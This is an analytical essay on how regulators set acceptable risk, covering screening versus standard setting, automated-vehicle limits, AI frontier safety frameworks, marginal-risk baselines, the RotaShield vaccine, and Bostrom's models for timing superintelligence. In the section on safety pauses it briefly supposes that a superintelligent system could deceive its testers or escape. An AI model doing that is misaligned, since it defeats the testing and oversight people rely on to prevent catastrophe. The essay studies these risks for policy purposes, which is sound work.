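### Old hazards stay and new ones wait

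Under what Huber called standard setting, a company may sell a product until a regulator shows that it is too dangerous. Under screening, the company must show that the product is acceptably safe before selling it. Congress mostly chose standard setting for old hazards and screening for new ones. When Huber wrote, regulators set standards for cars and coal but screened aircraft and nuclear power plants. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) screened new food additives but left alone many substances that scientists had regarded as safe in the late 1950s.

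The burden of proof often decides the outcome. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out a workplace limit on benzene, which causes cancer, because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had not shown that the limit would reduce a significant risk. The FDA, by contrast, can refuse a new additive just because it doesn't know enough about it. Suppose the evidence suggests that a chemical kills between 0 and 20 people a year. That is too uncertain to prove the chemical either safe or too dangerous, so it stays in use if it is already there and is kept out if it is new, even though no one has claimed that a death from a new chemical is worse.

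Screening also makes the company pay for the information. Huber gave the example of a pesticide that needs $20 million of tests. A maker that expects to earn only $19 million from it will never apply, even if the pesticide is completely safe and farmers go on using something worse. The cost is easier to absorb for large products. Huber thought this was one reason nuclear plants grew bigger and pesticides less specific.

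Delay also hurts a company waiting for a licence, which earns nothing while its patent runs down. It helps a company waiting for a new standard, which saves the cost of complying and so has a reason to prolong the process through legal challenges. Regulators usually take account of what the industry can afford when they set the standard. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a limit on cotton dust that, by OSHA's own estimate, would leave 15 percent of textile workers with a lung disease, because a stricter limit would have cost the industry too much.

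Huber attributed the double standard to Congress's belief that keeping a new hazard out is cheaper than cleaning up an old one. Owners and customers notice the money spent on cleanup, while people who miss out on the benefits of an excluded technology usually don't know what they have lost. He doubted that the reason was better knowledge of old hazards, since regulators were still uncertain about asbestos and wood fires. He also doubted that it was simply a greater fear of rare disasters, since old technologies cause those as well.

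Congress had some reason to set stricter standards for new power stations than for old ones. It is cheaper to design a clean station than to rebuild a dirty one, so even a regulator who counts every death the same could reasonably demand more of new stations. But if the standards are too strict, owners will keep their old stations running.

Huber's remedy was to compare products that do the same job. The FDA approved the sweetener aspartame after ten years, but the law did not allow it to do so just because aspartame was safer than saccharin, which was already on sale. The agency also banned a plastic bottle because traces of a carcinogen leaked into the drink, and it had no power to consider how many people were injured by exploding glass bottles. Both cases illustrate the modest principle that anyone who treats two similar risks differently must give a reason.

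Huber was less convincing in claiming that new products are "almost uniformly safer" than the ones they replace. He gave no figures, and screening has prevented at least one disaster. In the early 1960s the FDA held back thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, most of them in Europe. In 2016 Congress narrowed the gap between the rules for new and existing chemicals by ordering regulators to review those already in use.

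### Technologies that arrive before the rules

Not every new hazard has to pass a test. In *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), Wansley argued that American agencies often act too late. To make a rule, an agency must usually publish a proposal, answer the comments it receives, estimate costs and benefits, and defend the result in court. It can rarely do this for a technology whose effects nobody has measured, and companies can slow it further by flooding it with comments. So the agency waits while the industry gains customers, employees and political allies. By the time the agency can justify a rule, the industry may be strong enough to stop it.

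Wansley's main examples were fracking and e-cigarettes, and he admitted that he could not prove the pattern holds in general. The pattern is compatible with Huber's account, because Huber described products that a screening law covers and Wansley described products that none does. Whether a screening law covers a product can depend on when Congress last legislated on something similar.

Driverless cars and chatbots mostly belong to Wansley's group. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so a driverless car that meets the standards for ordinary cars needs no federal approval, although California and some other states require permits. Chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people without needing any regulator's approval. The public may want new machines to be far safer than people, but American law has often set easier entry requirements for them than for a new sweetener.

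Wansley proposed letting agencies impose a temporary moratorium on a risky technology while they run experiments with it. When the experiments end, the agency must either write a rule or lift the moratorium. This resembles screening, except that the agency organises the research and cannot wait for the applicant to give up. The approach would suit driverless cars, whose crashes are easy to count. Wansley did not recommend it for everything, because some harms take decades to appear and an experiment with a catastrophic risk may be unethical or impossible.

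### How safe is safe enough, in numbers

Some regulators state exactly how much risk they will allow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites limits from aviation and nuclear power. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. This limit applies to each kind of failure separately. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred such kinds, which makes the total one in 10 million per flight-hour. For a British nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable, the same figures that HSE uses for the public.

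European rules for automated vehicles rely more on comparisons with human drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and make the roads safer overall. A German government ethics commission said in 2017 that licensing them is justifiable only if they can be expected to cause less harm than human drivers. An EU regulation of 2022 suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but lets manufacturers use a different measure if they can justify it.

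| Rule | Limit | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| American aviation | 1 in a billion per flight-hour for each catastrophic kind of failure | None |
| British nuclear plants | 1 in 10,000 a year at most, ideally below 1 in 1,000,000 | None |
| British automated vehicles | At least as safe as a careful and competent driver | Good drivers |
| German ethics commission | Less harm than human driving | All drivers |
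| EU automated vehicles | About 1 death per 10 million hours | Existing crash data |

A car that kills 80 people where human drivers kill 100 would meet the German commission's condition. It would fail the British one if careful and competent drivers would have killed only 50. To apply the EU figure, suppose that human drivers have the American death rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles and average 30 miles an hour. They would kill 3.3 people in 10 million hours, and the car would kill 2.6, well above the suggested limit of one. All three rules are reasonable attempts to define "safe enough", but two of them would keep out a car that saves 20 lives. The British rule does so because its comparison excludes the drunk and careless drivers whom the car would also replace.

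### What AI companies use in place of numbers

Limits of this kind hardly exist for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Their developers have published safety frameworks describing what they will do if a system becomes dangerous. Most of these frameworks define danger by capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and do not state how much risk of death is acceptable.

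Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined 12 of these frameworks and found none that stated a tolerable risk by combining the severity of a harm with its likelihood. OpenAI came closer than most. It defined severe harm as death or serious injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but did not say what chance of such harm it would accept. That definition covers both a one-in-a-million yearly chance that 5,000 people die, which means 0.005 expected deaths a year, and a one-in-a-hundred chance, which means 50.

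Legislation has a similar gap. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These definitions specify how large a disaster must be, but not how unlikely it must be. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, found that no major regulatory framework for AI, including the EU's, defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* described the thresholds in use as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

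Reluctance is only part of the reason. Anterola and colleagues tried to work out limits for the misuse of AI from a simple formula:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with AI and without it. For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate that the world already loses about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they decided there was too little evidence to set a limit. An airliner's engineers can test a part thousands of times and look up how often similar parts have failed. A company that wrote "one in a million" into its framework without such evidence would only look more careful.

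Even a rough limit would be useful, though, because a company would have to raise it in public. By contrast, it is hard to tell when "meaningful" help with a weapon means something more dangerous than it did a year ago.

### Added risk and the moving baseline

Many AI companies judge a new system by its marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with some baseline. This is often sensible, since a chatbot that repeats a dangerous recipe adds little risk if anyone can already find the recipe in a library. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends this approach where AI makes an existing danger worse, provided the increase is measured in deaths rather than as a percentage. A 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more additional deaths than the same percentage rise in deaths from sharks.

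The result then depends on the baseline, which might be a world without modern AI, the company's own last system, or whatever its competitors already sell. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had frameworks that referred to competitors' systems in this way. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly capable system without comparable safeguards, as long as relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

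Suppose cyberattacks on hospitals kill 100 people a year before AI, and each developer may release a system that raises the toll by up to 10 percent over the most dangerous one available. If every release uses the full allowance, the toll grows like this:

| Releases | Deaths a year | Increase over the last release | Increase over the world before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
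| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 259 | 10% | 159% |

The toll has more than doubled even though every developer has kept to the rule. If the baseline had been fixed at 100, the second release would have broken the rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned that using existing systems as the baseline could make total risk grow exponentially, as it does in the table. An allowance of 10 deaths per release would slow the growth, but the toll would still reach 200 after ten releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers did not consistently say which baseline they had used, so outsiders may be unable to add up the increases.

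A competitor's carelessness is also a poor excuse when harm depends on the number of users. Two chatbots might each have 100 million users and contribute to two deaths a year with good safeguards or ten with weak ones. If one company has good safeguards and the other has weak ones, 12 people die each year. If the safer company relaxes its safeguards to match, 20 die, and its competitor's record does not offset the eight deaths it has added. Williams and colleagues made the same point about bad health advice and suicide, adding that an aircraft manufacturer could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

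Marginal risk can also look small because the total risk is already very high. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the idea of marginal risk excuses unacceptable risks. If three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 99.2 percent. If one developer dropped out, the chance would still be 96 percent, so each can say that it adds only about three percentage points.

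European transport regulators have long used a similar-sounding rule, that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing ones. But a new train usually replaces an old one, while a new AI system often adds its risk to that of the systems already in use. Huber's proposal is limited in the same way, since comparing a product with its rival is misleading unless people will use one instead of the other.

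### What waiting for safer cars could cost

Because driverless cars replace human drivers, researchers can estimate how many people would die while a regulator waits for the cars to improve. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) presents a model for this purpose. The user chooses how safe driverless cars are at first, how fast they improve, how quickly people adopt them, how much people drive, and how much safer ordinary cars become. The model estimates yearly deaths with and without driverless cars under those assumptions, but it does not predict which assumptions will come true.

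The basic calculation for one year is simple:

lives saved = deaths without driverless cars × share of miles they drive × reduction in their death rate

If crashes kill 36,640 people a year, cars that are 10 percent safer and drive 1 percent of the miles would save about 37 of them. Cars that are 90 percent safer and drive 80 percent of the miles would save about 26,400. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes late, and an early release matters mainly because it could bring forward the time when much safer cars drive most of the miles.

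RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined.

| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

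In the early scenario, the cars become about 90 percent safer by 2035 because they learn from driving more miles. Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths, even though people adopt nearly perfect cars faster. RAND's full report, *The Enemy of Good*, compared releasing the cars when they were 10 percent safer with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer, and found no conditions in which waiting saved more lives in the long run. The totals were similar only if the cars improved quickly without being in wide use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

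Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271.3 million miles, which is less than 0.01 percent of the roughly 3.3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. This is weak evidence about deaths, but it suggests that a company can reach a high standard with a small fleet. Waymo still had to develop the cars on public roads, so regulators should perhaps allow limited fleets early. Requiring a strict test before such cars are sold to everyone may then cause fewer deaths than RAND feared.

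The model also doesn't address other ways to reduce road deaths. In *Selling AI*, Bailey and Erickson (2019) argued that safer vehicles, better roads and stricter rules could bring deaths close to zero without any AI. If a country did that, far fewer people would die because of a delay in introducing driverless cars. But lower speed limits and sobriety checks have been available for decades, and it would be wrong to count on safety improvements that nobody is about to make.

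Early deaths might also lead to a ban. Kalra said that a major backlash against even a fairly safe car could stop the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all, and suggested releasing the cars somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND's two scenarios include no ban, but their totals show how likely one would have to be to change the answer. Suppose that an early release leads to a permanent ban with probability *p*, that the ban comes before the cars have saved anyone, and that waiting avoids it. Early release is then better if:

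(1 − *p*) × 1.1 million > 580,000

That is true as long as *p* is below about 47 percent. A ban that ended after a few years would do less damage, so the probability would have to be higher still.

So far, backlash has fallen on companies more than on the technology. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) blamed the upheaval at Cruise partly on how the company handled the aftermath of a crash in which one of its cars dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. Cruise's owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the robotaxis, while Waymo kept expanding in the same city.

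Some people draw a much bolder conclusion from the same reasoning. *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, a post on the technologist Brad Templeton's blog, estimates that each year of delay leads to 10,000 to 20,000 American deaths. Its example is a terrible prototype that kills one person every million miles. Testing it for 100 million miles would kill 100 people, far fewer than the 10,500 a year that a mature version might save. The post does not recommend this, and it acknowledges that the deaths would be for nothing if the cars never became safer than people. The company would also have killed those 100 people itself, many of them pedestrians who never agreed to take part. A company that can put trained safety drivers in its prototypes has no good reason to test without them.

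Airbags are a more ordinary case of learning from use. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo researchers, reports that airbags had killed an estimated 320 Americans by 2009 and saved about 50,000 by 2017. Early designs endangered some passengers, and engineers improved them. A rule that kept airbags out of cars until they killed nobody would have caused many more deaths than it prevented.

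### The rotavirus vaccine

Regulators and a manufacturer once gave up a vaccine that probably saved more people than it harmed. It protected against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. In the late 1990s rotavirus killed perhaps 20 to 40 children a year in the United States and more than 400,000 worldwide, nearly all of them in poor countries. The FDA licensed the first vaccine against it, RotaShield, in August 1998.

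By July 1999 doctors had reported 15 vaccinated babies with intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides into the next part and blocks it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to stop using the vaccine, and its maker, Wyeth, withdrew it in October. Later studies estimated about one extra case for every 10,000 babies vaccinated. The trials before licensing had found five cases among some 10,000 babies, too few to distinguish from chance.

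About four million babies are born in the United States each year. Vaccinating them all would have caused around 400 cases of bowel obstruction. If 1 percent of the affected babies died, the vaccine would have caused four deaths a year, and if it was 80 percent effective, it would have prevented between 16 and 32. Counting deaths alone, keeping the vaccine would probably have been better even for Americans. But hundreds of healthy babies would have needed emergency treatment, and companies were already developing other vaccines.

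In a poor country, the vaccine's benefits were far larger relative to its harms. Suppose rotavirus kills one child in 300, the vaccine prevents only half of those deaths, and a quarter of the babies with a blocked bowel die because they live far from a surgeon. Among a million vaccinated babies, the vaccine blocks the bowels of 100 and kills 25 of them, but prevents about 1,670 deaths from rotavirus.

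Other countries could still use the vaccine after the American decision, but a health minister would have found it hard to recommend something that Americans considered too dangerous for their own children. The United States licensed a replacement in February 2006, and the World Health Organization did not recommend rotavirus vaccines for every country until 2009. Nearly three million children died of rotavirus between the withdrawal and the American licence. RotaShield could not have saved most of them, since many poor countries would have struggled to buy and deliver it. But if it had reached only one child in ten and worked half the time, it would have saved about 140,000.

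The wait produced better vaccines. The makers of the two main replacements tested each on more than 60,000 babies, enough to rule out a risk as large as RotaShield's. Withdrawing RotaShield may also have prevented some deaths that are hard to count, because parents who distrust one vaccine may refuse others. These benefits could justify the withdrawal in the United States, but they are much too small to justify going without a vaccine in places where rotavirus killed one child in 300.

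### Whether a mistake can be undone

The babies with blocked bowels could be identified from their medical records, but nobody can tell which children who died of rotavirus would have survived with RotaShield. Officials who delay a useful product therefore rarely have to answer for the resulting deaths. One remedy is to require them to estimate, for every delay, how many deaths it would cause as well as how many it is supposed to prevent.

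But people who want strict entry tests have a good argument even when those deaths are counted. Hudson Institute's *Technological Innovation*, an older essay, imagines that American officials in 1890 had accurately forecast 50,000 road deaths a year, and concludes that they would never have allowed the car. The essay presents this as a warning against demanding too much proof. It could equally be a warning against having no test, because once people had built suburbs, shops and jobs around the car, no government could have withdrawn it, whatever it learned about the deaths.

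Suppose a new product has a 90 percent chance of saving 100 lives a year and a 10 percent chance of killing 500. Two years of harmless testing would show which it does.

| Choice | Expected lives saved over ten years |
|---|---|
| Release now, and withdraw it after a year if it proves dangerous | 850 |
| Test for two years, then release it if it is safe | 720 |
| Release now, with no way to withdraw it | 400 |

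Testing first results in 130 more deaths if the product can be withdrawn, but 320 fewer if it can't. The probabilities and the value of each life are the same in both cases, so someone who counts every death equally has reason to demand a much stricter test for a product that can't be withdrawn. Newness matters here because a new product can still be tested before release, while cars are already in use.

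A robotaxi fleet is close to the first row, since California's Department of Motor Vehicles could order Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways in November 2026 without a new law. Chatbots are harder to withdraw because so many people and businesses depend on them, but a company can change the version it runs. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, is closer to the last row. Its developer cannot recall the copies, and other people can remove its safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still recommends judging these models by their marginal risk, but warns that a comparison at the time of release does not show how much harm later changes could do. It calls for the most intensive testing when such a model is more capable than any closed system. An unsure developer could first offer the model through its own website, where it can still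 switch the model off, and publish the files once it knows more.

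## Many deaths at once, and the case of advanced AI

A product that nobody can withdraw is most dangerous when one failure could kill many people. Some researchers fear that advanced AI will be such a product. In earlier debates about airliners, chemical plants and nuclear waste, economists and regulators argued over whether many deaths in one disaster are worse than the same number of separate deaths.

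### A thousand deaths together or apart

Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, described several risks to a group of 1,000 people, each with an expected toll of one death. The last column below shows how bad each risk would be to someone who thinks twice as many deaths are four times as bad.

| Risk | Chance that anyone dies | Most who could die | Badness |
|---|---|---|---|
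| A. Each person separately runs a 1-in-1,000 risk | 63% | 1,000 | 2 |
| B. There is a 1-in-10 chance that everyone faces a 1-in-100 risk | 10% | 1,000 | 11 |
| C. There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone dies together | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| D. Two people each run a 1-in-2 risk and the rest run none | 75% | 2 | 1.5 |

Risk A might be the risk to 1,000 careless drivers, and Risk C the risk to 1,000 people who live below a dam. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both. Linnerooth-Buyer pointed out that someone could still prefer A to C, either because they think a large death toll is disproportionately worse than a small one or because they dislike having one event determine whether everyone lives or dies.

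Giving extra weight to large tolls is hard to defend, because it gives a person who dies with 999 others a stronger claim to protection than a person who dies alone. It also conflicts with fairness, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney argued in 1980. Most people think it fairer to spread a risk over 1,000 people, as in A, than to concentrate it on two, as in D. But A could kill three people, or 30, while D can kill only two, so anyone who gives extra weight to large tolls must prefer D.

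Linnerooth-Buyer replied that Keeney's argument assumes that only the possible numbers of deaths and their probabilities matter. Someone who dislikes shared fates can prefer A to both C and D without contradiction. That is correct, but it doesn't show that satisfying the preference justifies any extra deaths. A government that removed one Risk C when it could have removed two Risk A's for the same money would let one more person die on average.

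Disasters also cause harm beyond the deaths themselves. They can overwhelm hospitals, ruin a town's only employer and leave children with no relatives. But the economist Richard Zeckhauser reasoned that when whole families die together, fewer people are left to grieve. Someone who counts every death equally can take account of all these effects without giving the victims of disasters more weight.

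There is little evidence that the public gives deaths more weight when many happen at once, either. The size of possible accidents did not explain the London Underground premium, and in HSE's survey people gave large death tolls less weight than simple counting would. People do worry more about hazards that could cause a catastrophe, but Linnerooth-Buyer noted that these hazards also tend to be unfamiliar and hard to control. This makes it hard to tell how much of the worry comes from the possible death toll.

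Zeckhauser and his fellow economist Kip Viscusi argued that governments should save as many lives as they can, and attributed other choices to the limits of human rationality. Linnerooth-Buyer objected that people trade some safety for other things every day, and that nobody overrules shoppers who misjudge toothpaste. The comparison with shopping is weak because a person who buys bad toothpaste mostly harms himself, while a public that overspends on preventing disasters takes protection away from other people.

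### Limits for industrial sites

Some regulators nonetheless set limits on large accidents, separate from their limits on each person's risk. They cap the estimated frequency of accidents at a site that kill at least a given number of people, and the cap falls as that number rises. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its yearly probability is above 1 in 5,000. Analysts often extend this limit to other tolls by dividing the allowed frequency by ten for each tenfold increase in deaths. Dutch planners have used a stricter guide, which divides it by 100.

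| Deaths in one accident | British limit, extended | Dutch guide |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in a billion a year |

The extended British limit gives an expected death roughly the same weight whatever the size of the accident, since frequency multiplied by deaths is 0.01 in every row. In the Dutch guide, that product falls from 0.0001 for ten-death accidents to 0.000001 for 1,000-death accidents. The guide therefore gives one expected death in a 1,000-death accident as much weight as 100 expected deaths in ten-death accidents.

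A planner could defend part of this very large premium without valuing anyone's life more. Engineers have seen many small fires and leaks, so they can check their estimates of those risks against experience. They have no such record for very rare disasters at chemical plants, so an estimate of one in a billion could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

These limits are no use for a technology that might kill everyone. Extended to 8.2 billion deaths, the British limit would allow a yearly probability of about 1 in 820 billion, and no developer could demonstrate that the risk is that low. The limits are also meant for single sites, and a technology that people use everywhere may have far greater benefits than any factory.

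### How extinction differs

Even if every death counts the same, a small chance of extinction is very serious. A 1 percent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people means 82 million expected deaths. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.19 million people die on the world's roads each year, so 82 million is about 69 years of road deaths. A 1-in-6,900 chance of extinction means about as many expected deaths as one year of road deaths.

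Someone who accepts cars can therefore be much more cautious about AI without thinking that a death caused by AI is worse. The neighbour who wants driverless cars because they would kill 80 people instead of 100 could compare expected deaths in the same way and oppose a more powerful system. But people also have to compare what each technology does for them, so the size of the risk isn't enough to decide the question.

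Risks with the same expected number of deaths can also have different outcomes. If every person on Earth separately ran a 1 percent risk of death, about 82 million people would die. The more than eight billion survivors could look after orphans, compensate families, find out what went wrong and stop it from happening again. With a 1 percent chance of extinction, each person's risk is the same, but either nobody dies or all 8.2 billion people do, leaving no one to compensate or to learn from the mistake.

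A designer who makes the same gamble for 100 rescues can rely on the average, but humanity also can't do this with gambles on extinction, because it could not try again after losing one. If ten projects in turn each carried a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the chance that one of them did so would be about 9.6 percent.

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from being born. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would disagree. Today, 82 million people would survive the first war, and their descendants could rebuild. If people would otherwise have about 130 million babies a year, extinction would prevent about 130 billion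 lives over the next thousand years alone.

Philosophers disagree about whether that is a loss. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway matter, and a person who is never born is not harmed. On an impersonal view, a world without those 130 billion lives is worse even though nobody is there to miss them. If AI systems replaced us and had good lives of their own, someone with an impersonal view might think that less would be lost overall, though the loss to the people they killed would be just as great.

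### Estimates of the chance

Nobody has measured how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so the figures in public debate are judgements. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

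Other estimates are hard to compare because people define the disaster differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a mean estimate of 14.4 percent for extinction within 100 years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei. Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, spoke in 2023 of a 20 percent probability of catastrophe. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a 10 to 25 percent chance that something would go very badly wrong for human civilisation. Some of these outcomes would leave most people alive, so multiplying the percentages by the world's 8.2 billion people would overstate the expected deaths.

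Kauk also put the survey question to 241 AI language models. Their answers varied much less than the researchers' did, with a median of 10 percent and the middle 90 percent between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models learned from what people have written, so their answers are not independent of human opinion, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

Estimates of the risk from advanced AI can move easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard event where Soares argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the median estimate of that risk rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent in roughly an hour. The death rate on American roads is measured, so a talk could not change it. The audience had chosen to attend,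 and the question told them to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, so their high estimates are weak evidence of what other people think.

Wide disagreement doesn't make the risk negligible. Suppose a sceptic thinks the researchers' median is 100 times too high, counts only outcomes that kill everyone, and settles on 0.05 percent. That still comes to 4.1 million expected deaths, more than roads kill in three years. To treat the risk as smaller than that of cars, she needs to be very confident that the researchers are wrong, and like them, she has no base rate to rely on.

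### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) argues that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might be worth even a high risk. He compares it to heart surgery that might kill a patient at once, when the patient will otherwise die within months. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure diseases and stop ageing.

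Bostrom's simplest rule is to launch if people can expect to live longer on average with superintelligence than without it:

chance of survival × life expectancy afterwards > life expectancy without it

Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. For life afterwards, Bostrom assumes that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that constant rate, people would live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years, on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone:

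(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

*x* < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%

The 97 percent limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people had 40 years left without a launch and 60 with a successful one, the limit would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good, it would be 67 percent.

The rule also assumes that people must launch now or never. In Bostrom's next model, they can wait while researchers make the system safer. Waiting a year lowers the risk of a failed launch, but some people die in the meantime. If the death rate is *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after it, and waiting reduces the risk at a rate *r*, launching at once is best only when the risk is below:

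(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1 in 40 and *m*₁ at 1 in 1,400. If each year of work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk, *r* is about 0.105 and the limit is 19 percent. The table shows what the formulas imply if launching today carries a 50 percent risk.

| Share of the risk that each year of waiting removes | Launch at once only if the risk is below | Best wait, starting from 50% | Risk at launch |
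|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The option of waiting therefore changes the answer far more than you would expect from the 97 percent figure. The longest waits come when safety work moves at an intermediate pace, because waiting achieves little if the work is slow and a short wait is enough if it is fast.

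Even these waits may be too short, because Bostrom's model overstates how many people die each year. It uses a yearly death rate of 1 in 40, which would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year. The actual figure is 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year. Most people are young enough that their deaths are decades away. If the formula uses the actual death rate and safety work removes 10 percent of the risk a year, launching at once stops being the best choice at a risk of about 6 percent instead of 19 percent.

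Bostrom's other changes can raise or lower the 19 percent limit. If people care 3 percent less about each successive year, it falls to 15 percent. If life after a launch is also twice as good, it rises to 25 percent. People may also value their first extra decade more than their hundredth, which favours waiting longer. Bostrom notes that few of us would accept a coin toss that would either double our remaining lifespan or kill us immediately.

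In a more detailed model, safety work speeds up once a superintelligent system exists, because researchers can test the system itself. The best plan is then often to develop it quickly and pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. If tests can also show how dangerous the system is, the length of the pause should depend on the results. This plan depends on researchers being able to study the system safely before its release. If the system could deceive its testers or escape, the catastrophe might happen during the pause.

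Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He acknowledges that the models cover only people alive today and leave out more exotic possibilities, such as AI systems with interests of their own. The models also assume that someone controls the launch date, which nobody does. He adds that a badly designed pause could push development into secret military projects. In earlier work, he argued that from an impersonal point of view even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

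### Humanity is not one patient

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström finds these limits inadequate and worries that politicians will take the calculations literally. His main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Whoever launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone, whereas a heart patient decides about his own life. Häggström asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, but not of every person, since that would amount to a ban.

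This is a serious problem for the surgery comparison on any theory of consent. Bostrom can reply that the people who would die during a delay have not agreed to wait, but a delay would only fail to save them, whereas a failed launch would kill people. Even a majority vote to launch would fall short of a patient's consent, because those who voted against launching would face the same risk. A surgeon can also tell a patient how many earlier patients died, but there is no such record for superintelligence because none has been launched.

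Häggström also doubts that people want what Bostrom's models maximise. He suspects that someone offered a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe would find the offer absurd. He gives no survey evidence for this, and people already accept such odds in surgery, though they do so for themselves and usually when they are ill. A healthy parent might accept a risk to her own life that she would never accept for her children.

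The interests of the old and the young also differ. Bostrom acknowledges that an old or sick person has more reason to want an early launch, while a healthy child has time to wait for a safer one. Averaging their prospects hides this conflict, much as an average death rate hid the danger to the people beside the fast roads.

In a footnote, Bostrom adds that the chance of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. On that reading, the simple rule allows a launch that would certainly kill 96 percent of people, chosen at random, and give the other 4 percent 1,400 years each, because the average is 56 years, which is more than 40. Each person's prospects improve, but almost nobody would think this made the deaths of nearly eight billion people acceptable.

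The most important omission is future people. A delay of a few decades could deprive many people alive today of their chance at a very long life, but it need not harm later generations, whereas extinction would prevent them from ever existing. Häggström adds that people alive today care about those generations, so a calculation of what present people want should include them.

Including future people causes a different problem. Häggström recalls that Bostrom once valued cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point at more than a hundred million human lives, and that he was uneasy about using this to guide policy too. With numbers like these, almost any sacrifice by people alive today could seem justified. A more modest view gives future people some weight, which is enough to favour a longer wait than Bostrom's models do.

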